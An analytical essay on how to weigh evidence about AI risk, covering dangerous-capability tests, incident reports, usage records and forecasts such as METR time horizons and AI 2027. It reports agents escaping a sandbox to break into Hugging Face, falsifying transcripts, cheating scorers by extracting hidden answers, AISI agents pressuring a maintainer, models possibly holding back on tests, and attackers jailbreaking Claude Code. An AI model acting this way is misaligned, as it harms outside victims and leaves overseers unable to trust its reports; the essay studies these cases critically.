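When a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, the result is less reassuring if a capable model would often fail too, whether because it held back or because the testers used poor tools. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability. A failure lowers that probability to 9% if a capable model would fail the test 10% of the time, but only to 33% if a capable model would fail half the time. Repeating the same test doesn't solve this problem, because whatever made a capable model fail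 the first time may affect every run.

Goemans and colleagues suggest fine-tuning as a check, since training a model on successful examples would make it hard for the model to keep holding back. Barnett and Thiergart reply that this works only where people can supply the examples. If a model could find a kind of software flaw that no person had found, nobody could train it to demonstrate that ability. Fine-tuning is therefore a better check on whether a model can carry out known attacks than on whether it can invent new ones.

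### What "cannot rule out" means

When a developer says it "cannot rule out" that a model has a dangerous ability, it means that its evidence of absence isn't strong enough, not that the ability exists or is even likely. If the developer requires 99% confidence that the ability is absent, the phrase applies both to a model with a 2% chance of having it and to one with a 90% chance.

Saying that an ability "has been shown" is a much stronger claim, because it requires the model to have succeeded. In August 2026 OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber ability in its safety framework. In September it wrote in the model's system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, that Astra "meets our Critical threshold". By this OpenAI means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in a wide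 range of well-defended software and work out how to attack them largely by itself. Outsiders can compare that statement with test results. AISI's later success with Astra on Zero Energy is consistent with it, but that test covered only one small simulated network.

Developers tend to fall back on saying they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability when their tests become saturated, meaning that models get nearly everything right. To argue that a model is incapable of some harm, they need to show that it fails at something the harm requires, and a saturated test no longer shows this. Passing doesn't prove that the model is dangerous either, because the testers chose tasks that are necessary for causing the harm but easier than causing it.

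In May 2026, AISI's collection of short hacking challenges was too easy to establish an upper limit on Mythos Preview's abilities. The model solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI could still estimate the shortest plausible time horizon, but the upper end of the estimate became extremely uncertain. Without the token limit, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate time horizons at all.

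Harder tests help for a while. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber set, and Sol solved 34. The unsolved challenges leave plenty of room to measure further progress. The Zero Energy test leaves less room. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as saying that "it was solved the first time we used it".

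Critics can object that it is impossible to refute a company's statement that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability. Nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability under every possible harness, budget and form of training, so a company could say this about any model indefinitely. It might do so out of caution, or because a product that may be dangerous sounds impressive.

The objection is right about the phrase on its own. But a developer can make it testable by naming in advance the result that would rule the danger out, as the threshold in Goemans and colleagues' template does. It could say, for example, that it will consider a version of a model unable to take over company networks if all of the following are true:

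- The model fails 60 times out of 60 on a range that is easier than real targets.
- Each run has up to 100 million tokens, and progress levels off well before the limit.
- Outside testers choose the tools and have fine-tuned the model on similar attacks.

At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on Zero Energy, the 60 runs would cost about $14,000, not counting the testers' time. The upper bound on the success rate would be about 5%, which is still too high if attackers can retry freely, since twenty attempts at 5% give a 64% chance of at least one success. With 300 runs, the bound would fall to 1% and the cost would rise to about $69,000.

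Barnett and Thiergart could still rightly say that a better harness might succeed, but the developer would at least have made a claim that a single success could refute. The developer would also have to repeat the test when the model, the available tools or the price of tokens changed. A developer that can't name any result that would change its mind should say that it has decided to take precautions, without implying that it did so because of its tests.

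The inability argument has already failed for models like Astra. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected this to happen as models improved, and said that developers would then have to argue that safeguards prevent misuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for Sol. But the claim that nobody can get past the safeguards is itself an absence claim. If testers fail to break them, the strength of that evidence depends on how many times they tried, how skilled they were and what tools they had.

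## Incidents and records of real use

Incident reports and records of use describe what happened in the world, which developers can only try to predict when they test models before release. These records cover real tasks with real consequences, such as stolen data or software that people use, so nobody has to guess whether the task resembled real work.

Incident reports seldom include the number of occasions on which the same thing could have happened. Ten AI-assisted break-ins would be alarming if criminals had made only 20 attempts, but much less so if they had made a million. Reports also seldom include a comparison, so readers can't tell whether the attackers would have succeeded without AI. They often come from the developer or the victim, who both have reputations to protect.

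Field evidence also arrives late, because someone has to be harmed or nearly harmed, and then someone has to notice, work out that AI was involved and decide to publish. A rise in reported incidents may therefore reflect better monitoring rather than more harm. Legal duties to report incidents mainly affect the decision to publish.

### An espionage campaign with one public witness

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

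The best-known claim is that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic bases this on the speed of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. These are good evidence of automation, since nobody can type several requests a second, but weaker evidence of AI's share of the work, which depends on how one measures work.

In two examples from the report, Claude's share of the work depends on how it is measured. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, Claude did between 86% and 99% of the work in each. But people, not Claude, chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack and made the final decisions about what data to take.

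Anthropic may also have undercounted the human work, because it could see only what the group did with Claude. People had to build the software that directed Claude, and Anthropic thinks the group later handed its access to other teams.

The report names no victims and lists no technical indicators, which are traces of an attacker that other organisations can look for in their own records. Outside security researchers criticised the lack of indicators when the report appeared. Anthropic says it notified the authorities and shared information with affected organisations, so some outsiders may be able to check its account, but the public can't.

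Some of Anthropic's report is easier to believe because it embarrasses the company. The operators got past Claude's safety training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including login details that didn't work. But Anthropic also had something to gain, and it argues in the same report that Claude's abilities make it crucial for cyber defence.

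Incidents in 2026 support the general claim that AI agents can carry out most of an attack by themselves. They don't confirm that Claude did so in this campaign, and the 80% to 90% figure still relies on Anthropic's own account. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure uplift, because a well-funded espionage group might have broken into a handful of the 30 targets without AI.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

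In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents, which are copies of a model working by themselves with software tools, were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other, but they got access to both. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, an online hub where people share AI models and datasets.

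This incident is better corroborated than the espionage campaign because the victim had its own records. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. According to OpenAI, the two companies made the connection on 20 July, when they found the same stolen credentials in their separate investigations and Hugging Face recognised the name of an OpenAI server. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, mentions commentators who wondered whether developers had staged such incidents to show off their products. The matching records make staging hard to believe in this case.

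OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) after six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

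The two reports agree on the main events but differ on some important points.

| Question | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents want from Hugging Face? | Solutions to their test tasks | Mainly clues to how the test was scored |
| Did they falsify records of their actions? | No attempt it observed affected the logs that graders or monitors see | At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain falsified entries |
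| How many of the tasks were impossible? | No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 (22%) | The benchmark's creators estimate 30–40% |

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers before the attack began, contrary to July reports by Fortune (2026) and other outlets that the agents were looking for answers. The agents didn't submit these answers because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

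The motive matters for prevention. If agents only wanted answers, a company could keep the answers somewhere safer. If they wanted to deceive the scorer, they could target any system that might contain information about the scoring.

The disagreement about falsified records is more serious, because both investigations relied on those records. The two statements may refer to different logs. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of the falsification method, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. They published without having seen OpenAI's report, so they couldn't resolve the difference.

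Their independence also had limits. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information, and the agreed questions left out OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the transcripts, and they noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in and that this affected some decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions.

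According to the joint report, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, about 6% used the message board and 3.5% joined the attack on Hugging Face. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. The 90% figure is more useful to a company that plans to run many agents together.

### Dangerous autonomy or poor security

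Many people blamed OpenAI's security, and its own report gives them most of their evidence:

- By 26 May, agents in training had gained internet access with the help of a message board, and an internal team noticed such behaviour at around that time.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop.
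- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI later established that its agents had done so.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests with some new restrictions.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face rogue AI agent attack*, by solomonh, quotes a security expert who thinks that what one person calls an escape, another would call a badly built sandbox (a closed test environment). In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper of Harvard criticises OpenAI for not already monitoring each agent's whole sequence of actions. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, says the agent did not go rogue, because it had a task and cheated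 to complete it.

The case for dangerous autonomy depends on what the agents did once they had the opportunity. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions allowed only one specified way of solving each task. Wijk and colleagues found that agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, but joined in anyway. The agents found previously unknown flaws. According to OpenAI, they went from controlling part of one machine to parts of several Hugging Face systems in under 13 hours.

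OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events, but its own findings make that description less convincing. It had unintentionally rewarded models for breaking out of bounds during training, and this behaviour became more common in one training run behind the research model.

The impossible tasks support both readings. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. OpenAI could have removed many of them. But real work also includes requests that nobody can fulfil, and a safe agent would report the problem and stop.

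Poor security can explain only part of the incident. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that the industry had run such tests for years and that the models' abilities were what had changed. Earlier models could have caused smaller incidents without anyone noticing, but they probably couldn't have carried out this one. Better containment would probably have prevented the break-in, but weaker or less persistent models would probably have failed even with containment this poor. The security company Recorded Future accepts both points in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. It puts most of the blame on the models' operators, but also places the agents at the highest level of its autonomy scale.

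The incident's implications for models that customers use are less clear. The expert quoted by solomonh suspects that OpenAI blamed an unreleased model partly to avoid restrictions on its existing products. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved used the research model, which supports OpenAI's account. But without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, nobody can tell whether Sol was less likely to take part.

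OpenAI also reports that its production software and instructions can make models over 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym. The remaining risk depends on the starting rate. For example, a hundredfold reduction from 50% leaves 0.5%, which would be 100 out of 20,000 agents.

### A case with a denominator

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar problem in the institute's own tests that month. It covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

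| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Ten out of 122 is 8.2% (95% Wilson interval, 4.5% to 14.4%). The rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol. If the two models were equally likely to do this, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

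Both calculations assume the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left behind accounts, materials and instructions, which later agents found and used. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore weaker evidence than nine separate decisions would be, and the interval understates the uncertainty.

The clean record of the other five models isn't very informative either. If AISI divided the 44 runs about equally, each model had about nine, which is too few to rule out even a one-in-four chance of misbehaviour per run.

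The rate also applies only to AISI's set-up. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Pinsent Masons notes that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. AISI doesn't know how far the agents understood that their actions were real. It could learn more by repeating the runs on a simulated internet, with a clear prohibition in half of them.

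AISI doesn't sell models, so it has less reason than a developer to exaggerate or play down what the models did. But it was reporting on its own mistake, and it admits it should have reconsidered open internet access as models improved. It plans to have METR review the incident.

These runs make it less likely that the agents' behaviour at Hugging Face was peculiar to OpenAI's models. Most of the trouble came from another company's model, yet AISI's agents also faced a hard task, targeted outsiders and cooperated with other agents without being asked. Unlike those at Hugging Face, they didn't break out of their test environment. Both cases involved models without their usual safeguards, so neither is good evidence of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use.

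### Activity, output and outcome

Records of ordinary use cover many more cases than incident reports do. A company or a software platform can count every change that thousands of programmers make, without asking anyone to join a trial. But these records mostly measure activity, such as how much code people write, rather than output, such as a finished new version of a program, or outcomes, such as whether anyone benefits.

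According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly. If the first two figures applied to the same programmers, each release would involve more than twice as much activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2).

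The extra code may still be useful. Releases can rise less than code output because programmers also have to decide what to build, review the code and test it. Suppose writing code takes a share *s* of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The time per release falls to (1 − *s*) + *s*/2.8 of what it was. Releases then rise by 30% if *s* is about 36%, which is a plausible share. The extra activity could also come from larger releases, or from code that people later throw away.

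Downloads are closer to the outcome but are also an imperfect measure. Users have limited time for new programs, and a release that fixes a serious fault may attract no new users. A buyer who wants to know whether AI will save money should give activity figures little weight and look for records of costs, faults and finished work.

Anthropic's measure of its own research has a similar problem. In September 2026, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work. If true, this is a large change in how the company works, but it doesn't show that research is going faster. Suppose people lead 74 projects, and Claude then leads 26 more that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude's share would rise from zero to 26% even if all 26 projects were worthless.

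Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. If the rating model wrongly credited Claude with 10% of the work that people led, a true share of 18% would appear as 26%. The February figure is evidence against an error that large, because the same error rate then would have produced a share of about 10% even if Claude had led nothing. The rise is therefore probably real, unless the rating method or the kind of work changed in between. Even if it is, "leads" may not mean what an outsider would take it to mean.

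Self-reported figures like these, including the 80% to 90% in the espionage report, would be much more useful if companies did the following:

- define the unit, such as tasks, hours or decisions, and publish the rules for classifying it
- say what the figure was before, using the same method
- report finished work and its results alongside activity
- let outsiders rate a random sample without seeing the company's ratings
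- publish the figure on a fixed schedule, whether or not it is flattering

Outside rating needn't be expensive, since a random sample of 200 items can estimate a share of about 26% to within about six percentage points. The raters would need to see confidential work, but a company could let them read it on its premises, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face transcripts. Asking employees how much AI helps can't replace outside rating, because the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

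Investigating an incident requires more access and time. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour back to the training that caused it and to judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR says this could take weeks or months, and suggests a quicker, narrower investigation first to establish the basic facts. Wijk and colleagues carried out something close to this narrower investigation at OpenAI. The cause in training was outside its scope, so outsiders still have only OpenAI's account of it.

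## Forecasts of what future systems will do

Nobody can test or observe a system that doesn't exist yet, so claims about future AI rest on trends in past measurements, expert judgement, or theoretical arguments about how such systems would behave.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Many forecasts rely on one chart, METR's plot of time horizons. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the test behind the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

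METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation arrives at the figure:

1. Professionals in software, machine learning and cyber security attempt the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours count as two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
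3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β* log₂(*h*/*t*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes on the task and *h* is the 50% horizon. *β* determines how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When *t* equals *h*, both sides are zero and *p* is 50%.

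On METR's original set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes, which makes *β* about 0.56. If the same curve held for very short tasks, GPT-5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 30 seconds.

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't show reliable performance. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. It expects them to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates to each other. Marcus is right that a 16-hour horizon at 50% success doesn't mean a model can be trusted with two days' work, but his objection doesn't show that progress is slow.

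People also misread the chart in other ways. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it, and models usually finish much faster than people. A model's even chance of success at its horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new contractor does in two hours than to what an experienced employee does.

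### Few long tasks, and a model that cheats

The horizon is least certain for the newest models, which forecasters care about most. METR (2026) expanded its test set in January to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

The choice of tasks also changes the trend. With the new set, METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Higher estimates for recent models and lower estimates for old ones make progress look faster. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models compared were the same or nearly the same.

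GPT-5.6 Sol caused a worse problem, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's June 2026 evaluation calculated the horizon in three ways:

- Counting attempts to cheat as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gives 11.3 hours (95% interval, 5 to 40 hours).
- Leaving those attempts out gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours).
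- Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, probably gives too low a figure, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it without cheating. But counting cheating as success would credit the model with skills it never used.

Equal steps on the chart can represent unequal improvements, even if every measurement is perfect. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for them. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that a claim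 of exponential growth in ability requires a scale on which every step is the same amount of improvement, and that no measure of AI provides one. The chart can still show that models complete longer tasks than they used to.

### One horizon, three projections

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. To project it forward, a forecaster doubles it once for every doubling time that passes. METR's fit to models since 2024 gives a doubling time of 89 days, and the original paper's fit since 2019 gives about seven months. Press accounts often use four months.

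| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 206 hours | About 3,500 hours |
| Four months | 96 hours | 768 hours |
| Seven months | 39 hours | 129 hours |

The projections range from one working week to about five after one year, and from about three weeks to well over a year and a half of full-time work after two years. The starting point is even less certain than the growth rate. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even with a fixed four-month doubling time, the projection after a year would range from 42 to 528 hours.

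Which doubling time to use depends on why progress sped up, and the data don't show why. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and being rewarded for success, and that they can't keep up that pace once this training takes up a large share of their computing budgets.

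The faster projection would be more plausible if AI were speeding up its own development, and METR has found some evidence of this at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's investigation, which ran from August to October. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considers that share very uncertain.

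METR also lists reasons the twofold figure could be too high. The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't weigh the evidence because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most useful, saying it could help other developers.

### Tests and real research work

Computers can score most of METR's tasks automatically, and reinforcement learning works best on problems that can be scored this way. Epoch AI found that AI progress had recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have accelerated as much in work whose results are harder to check.

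METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

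These are only two tasks, and METR's staff are judging a kind of work they do themselves. Still, designing an evaluation is more typical of a researcher's work than fixing a well-described bug. Anyone who projects the coding trend onto all of AI research has to assume that AI systems' judgement will improve as fast as their coding.

Companies' internal records are another check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

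In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such records to argue that forecasters have badly misjudged both current ability and its growth. He estimates that AI systems are 80% reliable on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections in the style of METR's chart give task lengths 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI.

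Part of this gap exists because METR's human times come from people new to the work, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If experts were ten times faster, the remaining gap would be only three- or fourfold. At one doubling every four months, models would close it in about eight months.

Naam replies that the gap is growing, at least for 80% reliability. OpenAI's figures suggest this may be because the 80% horizon is growing much more slowly than the 50% horizon. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two success rates for March and the two for October gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, and an 80% horizon that rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough, because two points can't establish a curve and the 80% figures lie far outside the measured range. But it shows how the same records can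 support both claims of rapid progress and Naam's complaint. A company that checks every result can benefit from a longer 50% horizon, while one that wants to leave agents unsupervised needs a longer 80% horizon.

### What experts expected

Experts can consider factors that trend lines leave out, such as new laws or a shortage of chips. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree that AGI existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, expected it in 2047.

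The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition is so demanding that a person could expect AI to transform programming within two years and still predict that AGI will arrive in 2050.

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), FRI says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to doubt a panel's assurance that a particular ability is decades away. It doesn't show that the 2050 forecast is too late, because benchmarks can saturate quickly without a matching change in real work.

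Individual forecasters have made the same error. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, and by early March she considered her forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

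Her forecast then became hard to grade because METR announced in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and her median was 24 hours. Even a precise forecast can be hard to grade if the measure it uses becomes unreliable before the forecast can be checked.

Ryan Greenblatt, another of the Hugging Face investigators, considered errors in the opposite direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had found some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and that such progress might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was a speedup of about two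 times, although the bottom of its range, 1.3, matches the top of his.

### How AI 2027 has fared

The best-known forecast of rapid AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In it, AI systems take over programming and then AI research, and far surpass human ability by the end of 2027. It describes one possible course of events rather than its authors' average expectation, but it gives enough dates and numbers for people to check it.

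*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the forecasting group's assessment of its own scenario, found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, 12 months of predicted progress would take about 18 months.

Some of the misses are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. In *tdko's Shortform* by tdo (2025), an online forum thread, one commenter noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best score was 75%. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found faults in 82 of its 500 problems. A programmer who solved every problem except those 82 would have scored 83.6% and also missed the target.

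Another commenter noted that the scenario's chart put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. He doubted that any model could close the gap that year, and none did. But Naam's version of the METR chart shows Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so on this measure the scenario was only a few months late.

By late 2026, whether AI progress was ahead of or behind the scenario depended on the measure used. Naam says the original scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Thezvi, a blogger who expects very fast progress, says METR's finding at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. Both could be right, because a company's research can speed up a great deal while people still supervise most of the longer tasks.

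This record makes it hard for people who expect either slow or fast progress to claim that events have proved them right. *AI 2027* predicted some developments too early, while the experts on FRI's panel underestimated benchmark scores. Those underestimates don't confirm any particular date for superintelligence. A planner should allow for abilities to arrive well before or well after the central forecast.

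### Arguments without data

Some claims about future systems rest on theoretical arguments rather than trends or surveys. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others argue that an AI system with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it achieve the goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. It implies that if a system competently pursues long-term goals, and nothing in those goals or its training rules such behaviour out, people should expect some of it. The argument gives no basis for estimating how likely anyone is to build such a system, when that would happen or how strong the tendency would be.

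The argument can still help testers decide what to look for. It would be much weaker if capable agents on long, difficult tasks regularly passed up access or resources that would help them, even when they had reason to think nobody was watching. The agents that broke into Hugging Face sought such access. Nobody had told them to learn how the scorer worked, but they treated doing so as a step towards their assigned goal. This is modest support for the argument, because they were seeking information for one test rather than lasting power, and they ran without their usual safeguards.

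METR's evaluation of Sol raises a harder question about what could count against such a theory. METR found it reassuring that Sol's cheating was obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour. If both good and bad behaviour counted as evidence of danger, nothing a model did could be reassuring.

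METR avoids this trap by saying that deep access to a company's internal systems would distinguish the two explanations. If investigators could trace an improvement to a change in training, and the improvement held up in tests the model could not recognise as tests, concern should fall. A theorist who stayed equally worried after that result would no longer be basing the worry on evidence about models.

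Arguments from incentives have a similar limit. Economists can infer without any data on AI that companies will tend to spend too little on preventing harm to others, but they cannot infer the size of the shortfall, because reputation, lawsuits and the views of staff all lead companies to spend more. The stronger claim that competition always makes companies put profit before safety would be refuted if companies repeatedly gave up large profits for safety without legal pressure.

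Recursive self-improvement, the theory that AI will build better AI in a self-reinforcing loop, has come closest to a numerical test. In the simplest model, each unit of progress speeds up research enough to produce another *r* units. If *r* is below 1, the gains shrink each round, and one initial unit leads to a total of 1/(1 − *r*) units. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains continue without shrinking. Naam estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In this model, that implies an *r* of 0.1 to 0.2, so the loop adds 11% to 25% to progress from other sources.

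METR's report on Anthropic came out two months later and makes a stronger loop more plausible, but it doesn't show that *r* has reached 1. Research can run twice as fast because of AI and then settle at that speed. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it, while METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't. If models kept improving for another year and the pace of research stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against an imminent runaway. A steady rise in that pace, without a matching rise in staff or computing power, would make one more likely.

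### Probabilities of catastrophe

Some researchers estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base decisions on these estimates (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, 2024).

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probability estimates for AI catastrophe lack the grounds that justify such estimates elsewhere. Insurers can count past car accidents because next year's accidents will resemble them. AI catastrophe has no such reference class, meaning a set of similar past events in which to count how often the outcome occurred. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number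 on it makes it seem better supported than it is.

People trust the judgement of some forecasters, such as meteorologists, because it is calibrated. When they say 10%, the event happens about 10% of the time. Nobody can check forecasts of extinction this way, because humanity has only one future to observe. As with model tests, ruling out a 1% chance would take about 300 cases in which the event doesn't occur.

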